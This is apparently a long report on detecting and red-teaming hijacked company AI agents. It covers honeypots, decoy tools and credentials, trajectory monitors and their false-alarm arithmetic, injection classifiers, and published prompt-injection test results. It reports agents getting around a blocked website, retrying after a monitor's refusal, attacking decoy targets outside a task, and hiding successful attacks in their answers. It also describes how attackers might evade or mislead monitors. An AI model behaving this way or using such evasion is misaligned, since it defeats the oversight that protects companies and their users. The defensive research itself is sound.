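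Attackers can also prepare their agents to avoid decoys. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) report that the attack agent Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed specific clues, and 19% of the time without them. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent can use such evidence to decide whether a machine is worth more effort. The models in the Horizon3.ai study may have attacked traps they recognised because they had no strong reason not to. But clues to widely used honeypot software won't necessarily expose a fake contract that a company wrote for one folder.

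### Agents caught in honeypots

Honeypots on the public internet have recorded a few attacks that probably came from LLM agents. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set up deliberately vulnerable servers and planted prompts in the servers' login messages and command outputs. They counted an attacker as a potential AI agent if it followed a planted instruction. To rule out humans, they also checked response time, since their own test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds.

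In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts and 8 potential AI agents, about one per million attempts. One of the attackers that followed the instructions often took more than ten seconds between commands, so it may have been a person. A later copy of the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, has data up to December 2025 and shows 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones that also passed the timing test. The 14 detections came from seven IP addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

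These counts are probably too low, because an agent that ignored the planted instruction would look like an ordinary bot. They are also becoming outdated. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that by late August, criminals and spies were using ARTEX, an open-source attack framework released in July 2026. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a separate network of decoy AI services that recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts of all kinds, so the total doesn't show how many agents were involved. Zenity also found attackers using other people's exposed AI services to run autonomous agents against third parties.

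Planted prompts will become less useful as developers train models to resist them. Pasquini and colleagues instead make the agent give information to reach the bait. For example, a decoy server might release its access keys only after the agent names its model and describes the change it wants to make. From such responses, they picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. In a separate test, they picked the software running the agent from four candidates 92% of the time. When they told agents to give a false name, the writing style still helped to identify the model. Investigators could use this method to link attacks by the same kind of agent, but not to identify who was running it.

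### Decoys inside one's own agent

Detecting that an outsider has exploited the company's own agent is a different problem, because the agent has legitimate access and may work near the decoys every day. But the company has the advantage of controlling the agent's tools and seeing every call.

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) uses decoys to detect agents that have obeyed planted instructions. It adds three fake tools, with names such as `export_all_user_data`, to the agent's tool list and puts five fake credentials in its environment. It also uses an allowlist of recipients, account numbers and web addresses. The software checks each tool call before it runs, so it can raise an alert before the data leaves.

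The evaluation included 512 attacks on each of four models. The system detected 117 of the 129 attacks counted as successful on GPT-4o mini, and all 125 on GPT-5 mini. It raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs with GPT-4o mini, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.8%. A comparison elsewhere in the paper reports no successful attacks on GPT-5 mini even without a defence, so it's unclear what counted as success in the 125 cases.

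The allowlist was also triggered more often than the decoys. On GPT-4o mini it was triggered 120 times, compared with 15 for the fake tools, and on GPT-5 mini 127 times, compared with 59. The fake credentials caught attacks designed to steal credentials but raised no alerts in the standard tests, because the agents never browsed the files that contained them.

Rassul and Rashid also tested attackers who knew about the defence. They argue that warning an agent about a decoy doesn't reliably keep it away, because agents called the fake tools 87 times despite such warnings. But that total covers all of these attacks, at least one of which told the agent to call a fake tool. An attacker who knows about the decoys can ask the agent for something else. Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that an attack using normal tools and an approved recipient would escape detection. The fake tools would also fail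 to detect the office-assistant attack, which uses only normal tools.

### When ordinary work touches a decoy

The claim that a decoy has no legitimate use is weaker for agents than for people. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but fetched a page containing a decoy key, decided to use the decoy instead, and lost its access. In a later run with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the decoy and did not use it. Ghifiardi recommends limited, reversible responses to decoy alerts, such as blocking the client for 15 minutes.

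The office assistant would probably open decoys often during normal work. If an employee asks for an overview of all supplier contracts, the search will return the fake ones too. The company could hide the decoys from search, but a hijacked assistant would use the same search and miss them too. A better approach is to put a fake password or web address inside the decoy contract and raise the alert only when someone uses it. This would reduce false alarms, but the alert might come after the contract has left the company. Decoy database rows can also cause false alarms, since a routine count of all customers may read every row.

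Decoys can also distort an agent's work. An assistant that reads a fake contract may quote its invented delivery terms to an employee. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues measured a related effect by adding irrelevant tasks to PentestGPT's task list. After about 60 additions, the rate at which PentestGPT chose the right task fell from 100% to around 20%. Three fake contracts should do much less damage, but counting false alarms wouldn't reveal that damage.

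Telling the assistant which files are fake would help it avoid both problems, but a hijacked assistant could then avoid the decoys. The software around the model can instead keep the list of decoys and remove any answer based on one before the employee sees it.

### OpenAI's tripwires

After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI listed "deception-based tripwires" among the detection measures it was adding to its research environment. It did not explain how they work or report any results.

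Some evidence suggests that decoy credentials would work on agents like these. OpenAI reports that on 10 July one of its agents found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, checked that the accounts had write access, and shared the credentials with other agents. A monitored decoy among the 14 would probably have raised an alert at that check, the day before agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems. However, anyone can find and try a credential in a public dataset, so such an alert would be harder to interpret than one from a closed research network. Agents taking a hacking test also have a legitimate reason to look for credentials on the target machine, so decoys would have to be outside the systems the agents are allowed to attack.

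## Telling exploitation from ordinary work

Permission checks, outbound filters and decoys mostly deal with one action at a time. In the office-assistant attack, the employee might have wanted any of the five actions, so a monitor that examines them separately has little evidence of an attack. In trajectory monitoring, a second model reads the whole trajectory, which is the ordered sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results in one session. It then judges whether the agent's actions, taken together, still serve the user's request.

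For the office assistant, this means comparing the web request at step 5 with what the employee asked for and what the assistant had read by then. A model can make this comparison for tasks that no rule covers, and even when there is no planted text to find.

Snowflake, a company that sells data storage and analysis software, has built a monitor of this kind for its employees' agents. Snowflake says OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents for behaviour that doesn't match what the user intended.

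### From log to verdict

Different products record the same event in different formats, so Snowflake's software first converts the log into a standard sequence. The model that judges the session doesn't need real passwords or employees' names, so the software then replaces identifying details with aliases that last for one session and redacts other sensitive data. If a final scan finds anything the software missed, it rejects the whole session and reports a failure.

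Redaction can preserve useful evidence if each secret always gets the same placeholder. Suppose an access key appears in a file and later in a web address. If the software writes "KEY-1" in both places, the judge can tell that the agent copied the key, even though the judge never sees the key itself.

Long sessions may not fit in the judge's context, so the software splits them into overlapping pieces. For example, it could divide a 200-event session into pieces of up to 50 events, each sharing 10 events with the next. The first piece would cover events 1 to 50 and the second events 41 to 90, so the second would contain both an instruction at event 48 and the resulting action at event 52. But no piece would contain both an instruction at event 20 and a leak at event 180. Snowflake combines the findings from all the pieces into one result for the session, but that helps only if the judge detected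 something in at least one piece. Repeating the user's request and a list of outside sources at the start of every piece would make detection more likely.

In a second account of the system, Snowflake describes two stages of judgement. A small, cheap model screens every trajectory and discards those that look harmless. A more capable model then examines the rest with added context, such as the user's role and permissions. Each model returns a decision, its evidence, a short explanation and a confidence score. If a model crashes or returns a malformed answer, the software records a failure, because treating the session as harmless would hide the fact that it was not fully assessed.

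Finally, a human reviewer can confirm the detection, mark the activity as authorised or ask for more context. The reviewer must give a reason, which nobody can edit afterwards. Snowflake treats the model's finding as a reason to investigate and leaves any conclusion about misconduct to people.

A judge that reads only finished sessions can't prevent the leak at step 5. The software could instead run the judge before each tool call, but this takes more compute and makes the user wait for each verdict. In a 200-step session, rereading the history before every step means reading $1 + 2 + \dots + 200 = 20{,}100$ steps instead of 200, although caching can reduce the compute needed.

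### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose attackers exploit 10 of the 100,000 sessions that a company's agents run. The company's detector catches 90% of exploited sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Precision, the share of alerts that are real, is about 0.9%. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, an analyst would spend about four working weeks finding nine attacks.

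In general,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of sessions that attackers exploit, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ is the false-positive rate. In this example, $\pi$ is 0.0001, $d$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.01. Improving the detector to catch all 10 attacks would raise precision only to about 1%. Reducing false positives has a much larger effect.

| False-positive rate | False alerts | True alerts | Precision |
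|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.001% | About 1 | 9 | 90% |

Axelsson (1999) described this problem for intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, arguing that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. The share of agent sessions that attackers exploit is unknown, so the 10 in 100,000 used here is only an illustration.

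Most tests of detectors hide the problem because they contain far too many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Attacked or abnormal sessions made up 16% to 86% of the test data in the evaluations that also included harmless sessions. None of the eleven varied that share.

Abbasi and colleagues calculated how several detectors would perform if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, 200 times the rate in the example above. One simple detector ranked a random attacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time, but its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

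That precision depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. The detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary ones and 38.7% of those that resembled attacks. Its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks. A company whose staff do a lot of security testing should therefore expect lower precision than one whose agents mostly answer customers, even with the same detector and the same number of attacks.

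### Snowflake's 610 flagged sessions

Snowflake tested its trajectory monitor on a fixed set of internal data. Reviewers examined 610 sessions that the monitor had flagged, looking at the original request, the agent's actions, evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
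| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Precision was 3.4% counting only the confirmed cases, and at most 8% if every unresolved case was also real. The authorised work included security reviews, troubleshooting, permission checks and analysis of monitoring data. According to Snowflake, neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context.

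Some of the 21 confirmed cases involved users misusing an agent and others involved agents going beyond what the user had asked, so a confirmed case wasn't necessarily an attack by an outsider. The total also includes attempts that other controls blocked. Snowflake designed this version mainly to detect cyber misuse by users, so the test is weak evidence about indirect prompt injection.

Snowflake doesn't say how many sessions the monitor examined to produce the 610 flags. But even that total wouldn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many harmful sessions went unflagged. The published figures are compatible with 21 missed sessions, which would mean the monitor caught half of the harmful ones, and also with 2,079, which would mean it caught 1%.

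Checking a random sample of unflagged sessions would help estimate the detection rate only if misses were fairly common. In the 100,000-session example, the detector misses one attack among about 99,000 unflagged sessions, and a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Staged attacks are a more practical way to estimate the rate, provided they resemble real ones.

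Snowflake says the results don't represent the monitor's accuracy in production. The monitor selected the sessions, the reviewers used conservative criteria, and 26 cases remained unresolved. Snowflake is also preparing to sell the monitor as part of its Cortex AI Gateway, and no outside group appears to have checked the results. Still, a seller has little reason to exaggerate its false alarms, so the 561 sessions of authorised work are probably the most believable part of the account.

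Snowflake reported better results in its second account. In one trial, the monitor examined about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff and flagged three people. Reviewers confirmed one case, in which an agent had shut down a process for every user of a cloud workspace. The other two were doing software development that looked like network mapping.

In that evaluation, three other models also reviewed every trace, including those the monitor had labelled harmless, and people checked any disagreements. This design is better because it could reveal cases the monitor missed. However, Snowflake doesn't report how many missed cases it found, and no person would have seen an attack that all the models missed.

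The monitor now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or fewer than 36 a day. Nearly all of the trajectories are presumably harmless, so its false-positive rate must be roughly 0.2% or lower. In the earlier example, a 0.2% rate would produce about 200 false alerts and 9 true ones, a precision of about 4%.

Snowflake's first account also mentions 98.2% accuracy in connection with faster models for its next phase, but accuracy is a poor measure when attacks are rare. In the example, a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate.

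### Rules, classifiers and trajectory monitors

| | Pattern rules | Injection classifiers | Trajectory monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they examine | Known phrases or fields | One piece of text at a time | The agent's steps, usually with the user's request |
| Cost | Very low | A small model for each tool result | Often a large model reading a long record |
| Delay | Almost none | Short | A wait before each call, or no protection until the session ends |
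| Typical misses | Reworded instructions | Attacks unlike the training data | One or two bad steps in a normal session |
| Typical false alarms | Text that quotes an attack | Ordinary tool results and writing about security | Troubleshooting and authorised security work |

Pattern rules work best on crude attacks. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the pattern rules of a self-built tool on 8,276 attack prompts from three benchmarks. The rules caught about 92% of prompts that openly told the model to ignore its instructions and about 99% of those requesting data theft, but only 35% to 45% of subtler planted instructions that lacked such phrases. A planted email that reads like an ordinary supplier request would probably belong to this last group.

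An injection classifier is a model trained to recognise planted instructions, usually before the text reaches the agent. It can catch rewordings that a fixed pattern misses, but it typically has no information about the user's task. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen classifiers on tool results from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. To get harmless examples, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without any attack or language model, so the results couldn't contain planted instructions.

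The classifiers flagged anywhere from zero to over 90% of harmless results. PIGuard, a widely used classifier, labelled the message "Password updated." an attack with full confidence. It flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo results. This would have interrupted 59.8% of tasks, because a task usually involves several tool calls and any of them can trigger a false alarm.

Even a 1% false-positive rate is a problem for long sessions. If the errors are independent, a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of tool results will interrupt about 87% of harmless 200-call sessions. A company comparing a classifier with a trajectory monitor therefore needs to know whether each false-positive rate is per tool result or per session.

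Liu's results also show that benchmark scores can be misleading. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete examples from BIPIA. The best classifier on the agent benchmarks, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on text resembling tool results. It caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, with almost no false alarms at its normal setting. Good classifiers can therefore be useful filters, but the company needs to test them on its own tool results.

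Harmless text about security is particularly hard to tell from an attack. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained a classifier that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure combining precision and detection rate, but it still flagged about a third of harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. When they added 419 harmless examples to its training data, the false alarm rate on similar hand-built examples fell from 48% to 0.1%, but the rate on the public prompts stayed at 31%. Changing the threshold didn't solve this either, because most of the false alarms had high confidence scores. With 999 harmless inputs for every attack, only 7% of the inputs the classifier flagged would be attacks.

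A judge that knows the user's request should avoid some of these errors. Liu gave two small general-purpose models the request and one tool result, and asked whether the result was meant to make the agent do something the user hadn't requested. At a 1% false-positive rate, the models caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks. The best classifiers caught more, so knowing the request didn't make up for the models' lack of specialised training. But the models didn't see the agent's later actions, so this test is only weak evidence of how well a judge would assess whole trajectories.

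Specialised training has its own drawbacks. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a small model trained to detect attacks from whole trajectories. On 1,722 test sessions, the model missed 12 attacks and raised 14 false alarms. In 11 of the 12 missed attacks, the agent had taken only one or two bad steps in an otherwise normal session, much as in the office-assistant attack.

The low error rate may also be partly due to the test data, which came from a synthetic benchmark called AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues found that the wording of AgentDrift's sessions revealed which ones contained attacks. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training sessions and 5% of attacked ones. Every detector they trained on AgentDrift, including their own version of *DriftNet*'s design, performed no better than chance on AgentDojo.

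Abbasi and colleagues had more success with AlignmentCheck, a set of instructions released by Meta for having a general-purpose model judge whether each action serves the user's request. The model receives the request and the agent's actions but not the tool results. Without training on either benchmark, AlignmentCheck ranked a hijacked AgentDojo session above a harmless one about 93% of the time. Meta had already tested the instructions on AgentDojo, so this result may be optimistic.

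Its alerts were less impressive, and their accuracy varied with the model and the benchmark. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, AlignmentCheck caught 90% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and flagged 17.3% of harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 88.3% and flagged only 3.8% of harmless ones, but on AgentDrift it flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions. Even the 3.8% rate would produce about 3,800 false alerts in the 100,000-session example.

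Looking at an agent's actions helps separate failed attacks from successful ones. When an agent ignores a planted instruction, a good classifier may still flag the text, but a judge of actions should flag nothing. In AgentDojo, the Claude judge flagged 6.3% of sessions in which the attack failed. A security team might want to log the failed attempts that the judge didn't flag, but it can deal with successful attacks first.

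### Getting fewer false alerts

The most direct response to the base-rate problem is to give the judge better context. Snowflake tried its monitor on about 6,000 sessions from staff doing authorised security testing. The monitor initially found potentially risky activity by every participant, but it issued no alerts once it took their permissions into account. Context can therefore remove false alarms, but this result doesn't show that the monitor would have caught a tester who went beyond the authorised work, because exempting the whole group would also have produced no alerts.

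In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ says that an outside attacker using an agent may behave much like a company's own agent testing its limits. He recommends checking what happened before and after the suspicious access, and whether the action fits the agent's role. For the office assistant, the most useful context might be the supplier's web address from the company's purchasing records. The monitor could compare that address with the destination at step 5 without interpreting what the employee meant by "deal with anything about suppliers".

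Another response is to combine several signals. Suppose the company in the example runs two detectors, each with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, and raises an alert only when both flag a session. If their errors are independent, they catch about 8 of the 10 attacks and raise about 10 false alerts. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%.

But detectors often make the same mistakes. An unusual but authorised security test might trigger both detectors. If 20% of the first detector's false alarms also trigger the second, about 200 false alerts remain and precision is only about 4%. Two models reading the same trajectory are therefore likely to help less than two signals based on different evidence, such as a model's verdict and a connection to a destination the company has never contacted. Use of a honeytoken is another good independent signal.

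If a monitor raises an alert only when all its detectors flag a session, an attack can escape by evading just one. A two-stage monitor has the same weakness, because the second model never sees sessions that the first discards. Using a cheap screening model is therefore a bad way to save money if it misses many attacks. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) explores combining rule checks with a model's judgement to keep the accuracy of an LLM monitor at a lower cost.

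*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a set of notes on a 2026 conference talk by two Salesforce security staff, describes a large-scale monitor for the agents that customers build on the company's platform. For privacy reasons, Salesforce can't inspect customers' prompts, so the monitor combines signals from records of what the agents do, including how often they query a database, how much data they access and whether they open fields that agents rarely use. It compares each session with the normal behaviour of the user, the agent and the customer's organisation. Comparing an agent with its own history reduces false alarms because agents are more predictable than people.

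The monitor reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts, which is a manageable workload. However, the notes don't include how many of the alerts are real or how many attacks the monitor misses. The speakers recommend adjusting detection to produce the desired number of alerts, so a low number doesn't prove that the monitor is accurate. At the time of the talk, alerts arrived 12 to 24 hours after the activity, and new agents caused extra noise for about two weeks.

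A company can also limit the checks to actions that could do serious harm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which deals with deception more generally, points out that checking only high-value decisions can improve precision because attacks make up a larger share of those cases. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 sessions, including 9 of the 10 attacks, try to send data to a new destination after reading a confidential file. The original detector, applied only to these sessions, would raise about 8 true alerts and 20 false ones, for a precision of 29%.

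The real precision would probably be lower, because harmless sessions in this group look more like attacks. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of them, it would raise about 100 false alerts and precision would fall to 7.5%. That could still be acceptable if each alert only holds one request while someone checks the destination. Stopping the agent's whole session at every alert would interrupt much more legitimate work. The company can log lower-risk activity for later review, but this won't help if the list of high-impact actions leaves out the one the attacker uses.

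## Red-teaming the agent and its monitoring

An attacker who knows that a company monitors its agents will try to avoid raising an alert. Companies can test their monitoring against such attackers by red teaming, which means making authorised attacks on their own systems to find what fails. The exercise should cover the agent and its monitoring together. If the office assistant ignores the instructions in nine planted emails but follows those in the tenth, the company also needs to know whether anyone noticed.

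The main advantage of staging attacks is that the testers know about each one, so they can count how many the monitor missed, which Snowflake's reviewers couldn't do. If they stage 60 attacks and 51 raise an alert, the monitor missed nine.

### From threat model to replay

The test cases come from the threat model. Each combination of an actor, an entry point and an asset becomes at least one case, and testers first check for the log event predicted in the threat model. Testers should also have some time to attack without a list, because the cases will not cover any attack the threat model omits.

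The testers then write a harm taxonomy, a document that defines which outcomes count as harm. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports that the taxonomies of Scale AI, which tests agents for other companies, usually have about 15 categories, including some specific to the client, such as giving bad legal advice. For each category, Scale writes examples of safe, bad and borderline output. Without the borderline examples, two testers could watch the assistant open a contract it didn't need and disagree about whether the attack had worked.

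Scale red-teams agents with automated prompts first, then with human testers. In one project for a professional services firm, the human testers got agents to break their rules 68% of the time in multi-turn tasks. This is Scale's own figure for one client, and it doesn't show whether any monitor detected the violations.

Next, the testers set up an isolated copy of the agent with the same model, prompt, tools and permissions as the real one. The emails and contracts should be invented, and a server run by the testers should stand in for the attacker's. The monitoring should match the real system's, up to and including the analysts' queue. Only one or two managers should know the timetable, since analysts who expect a test will probably respond faster than usual.

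For each staged attack, the testers record whether it succeeded, whether the expected log event appeared, whether an alert followed, and when a person learned of it. The repair depends on where monitoring failed. If the event was not logged, the software must be changed to log it. If the event was logged but no alert followed, the detection rule needs to be fixed. If there was an alert but nobody read it, the problem is staffing or routing.

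A red-team test case should continue after the monitoring blocks an action, because the agent may try again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safety test in which a second model has just refused one of the agent's commands. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried.

Attackers can also target the monitor. Connor Tabarrok of Equistamp, which evaluates the safety of AI projects, told IT Brew that attackers may be able to exploit the way a monitor interprets logs. If a second model judges the sessions, some test cases should include attempts to mislead that model as well as the agent.

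After fixing a failure, the testers replay the case, and they replay the whole set whenever the company changes the model, a tool or the prompt. One replay isn't enough, because a model can respond differently to the same text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that many successful attacks failed when they were rerun on the same models. If an attack works half the time and the fix does nothing, the attack still has a 50% chance of failing in a single replay, but only about a 3% chance of failing in five replays in a row.

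### What to measure

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{s}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of attempts and $s$ is the number that succeed. Testers should judge success by what happened in the environment, such as the contract's text reaching their server, because the agent's answer may look harmless.

The detection rate is the share of staged attacks that raise an alert. It is worth calculating separately for the attacks that succeed, since a monitor that judges actions should ignore the failed ones. If $d_s$ is the detection rate among successful attacks, the share of all attempts that do harm without raising an alert is

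$$U = \text{ASR} \times (1 - d_s)$$

If an agent obeys 2% of attacks and its monitor catches half of those, 1% of attacks succeed undetected ($U$ = 1%). $U$ is also 1% if the agent obeys 20% of attacks and the monitor catches 95% of those. But attacks succeed ten times as often in the second case, so good monitoring doesn't make up for a weak agent unless the alerts arrive early enough to stop the harm.

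Time to detection runs from the first harmful action to the moment a responsible person learns of it, so an unread alert doesn't count as detection. Missed attacks have no detection time, so an average over the detected ones looks better than it should. A less misleading measure is the share of successful attacks that someone knew about within, say, ten minutes. In a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, about 90% of IT leaders were confident of finding rogue agents, but only 26% believed they could gauge the effects within minutes, according to IT Brew.

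### Testing the office assistant

Suppose the company logs every tool call, flags web requests to new domains, and has a second model read each day's sessions overnight. The testers run four attacks and, for comparison, one harmless session, ten times each. The results below are invented. For the attacks, the log event and alert columns count only the runs in which the attack succeeded.

| Case | Attack succeeded | Expected log event | Event logged | Alert raised | Median time until a person knew |
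|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider's email; contract leaves through the web tool | 4 of 10 | Web request, with an external sender in the context | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes |
| Outsider's email; contract leaves through an image in the answer | 3 of 10 | Image request under the session ID | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Never |
| Employee asks for contracts unrelated to their job | 10 of 10 | File names and the employee's request | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 16 hours for those two; never for the rest |
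| Company blocks a website; assistant finds another way to reach it | 1 of 10 | Refused call, followed by the new one | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 40 minutes |
| Real supplier asks about delivery terms | No attack | Web request | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10, all false | Not applicable |

Of the 40 attacks, 18 succeeded, an ASR of 45%. Seven of those 18 raised an alert, so $d_s$ is 39% and $U$ is 27.5%. The most useful result, which these totals don't show, is that the company has no record of leaks through images.

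*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also recommends examining each task separately. In its tests, five kinds of attack succeeded 57% of the time on average, but their success rates and the damage they could do varied widely. A hijacked agent that sends a stranger a harmless email matters much less than one that runs a malicious program.

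Each attack on the office assistant needs a different fix. For the image leak, the chat window should log what it loads and accept images only from the company's own servers. The web leak raised an alert every time, but 25 minutes is too late to stop a contract that leaves in seconds, so the tool runner should hold requests to unknown destinations. The employee's requests are mainly a permissions problem, since a better detector wouldn't settle which contracts a purchasing employee should see. The assistant's way round the website block should also be closed, preferably by applying the block to all its tools.

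The testers then replay all five cases, including the harmless one, because the new restriction on web requests could also block the real supplier's website. If the image attack now fails ten times out of ten, that is encouraging, but its true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

### No misses in 60 attacks

The same arithmetic limits any small test. If a monitor's true miss rate is $m$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent attacks is $(1-m)^n$. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

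$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 60 attacks, this gives 4.9%. A single miss among the 60 raises the limit to nearly 8%. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of attacks, testers would need about 300 attacks without a miss, or about 3,000 to show that it misses fewer than 0.1%.

The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Sixty rewordings of one email may provide little more evidence than a single attack if the monitor reacts to something they all share. According to *AutoPI* (2026), attackers who adapted to twelve published defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero.

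There is good reason to be careful with reports of perfect scores. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones attackers will use, the agent could still be vulnerable in 2.3% of them.

In OpenAI's test with very difficult hacking problems, Astra never attacked decoy targets outside its task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 55.4% of the time. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

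### Results from 2025 and 2026

Testing an agent only against old attacks can make it look safer than it is. CAISI, working with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates settings such as an office and a bank. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and measured them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked well in the other three settings.

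CAISI also repeated five kinds of attack 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The tested model is old, but both lessons apply to any replay set. A new model may pass all the old cases and still fail new ones, or pass a case once and fail it on a later attempt.

The public competition tested newer models in 41 scenarios covering office-style tools, programming, and agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Testers successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios counted in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout, with no sign that testers were running out of ideas.

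Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the strongest model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same pattern. A company that wants demanding test cases should therefore develop some of them against the most resistant model available, even if its own agent uses another.

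Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, also supplies tests that model developers often quote. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an earlier result from late 2025. A strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. In some scenarios the attack evidently kept failing however often it was repeated, so testers have to measure the effect of repeated attempts directly.

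Developers have reported much lower rates in 2026. Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5 uses 28 newer scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models. OpenAI's September system card for Astra uses 1,810 attacks from two rounds of Gray Swan's testing. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Anthropic's test (1,130 attacks) | OpenAI's test (1,810 attacks) |
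|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |

Sol's two results differ by seven points, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are not directly comparable. Both developers still found large improvements over their previous models. However, the attacks came from a fixed collection, and attackers who adapted to the new models might succeed more often.

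Even the ranking of the models can depend on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own automated attacks, planted instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. Luna was the most resistant of the three in this test but the least resistant in Gray Swan's. This may be partly because OpenAI trains its models against the same kind of automated attacker. TechRepublic warns that these percentages aren't the probability of a breach in real use.

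Academic and industry benchmarks still produce some very high attack success rates. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 215 scenarios involving 24 workplace services, such as Gmail and Salesforce. The scenarios left it partly unclear what the user had authorised. Without a separate defence, attacks succeeded between 32% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. Hu and colleagues tested the malicious logging tool described earlier on 18 combinations of model and tool server, and found success rates from 62.64% to 100%. A company's own agent may have different tools and much vaguer instructions than those in a benchmark, so a low rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed against that agent.

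### Tests that also measured detection

Most of these figures measure only whether the agent obeyed. The competition also scored whether the agent's final answer revealed the attack. A program checked for the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model then scored the answer on criteria that always included concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer also passed the check in about 53% of those. Opus 4.5's answer passed in 24% of the attempts where it took the harmful action. An employee reading only the answers would have missed many of the successful attacks, although a monitor reading the tool calls might have caught them.

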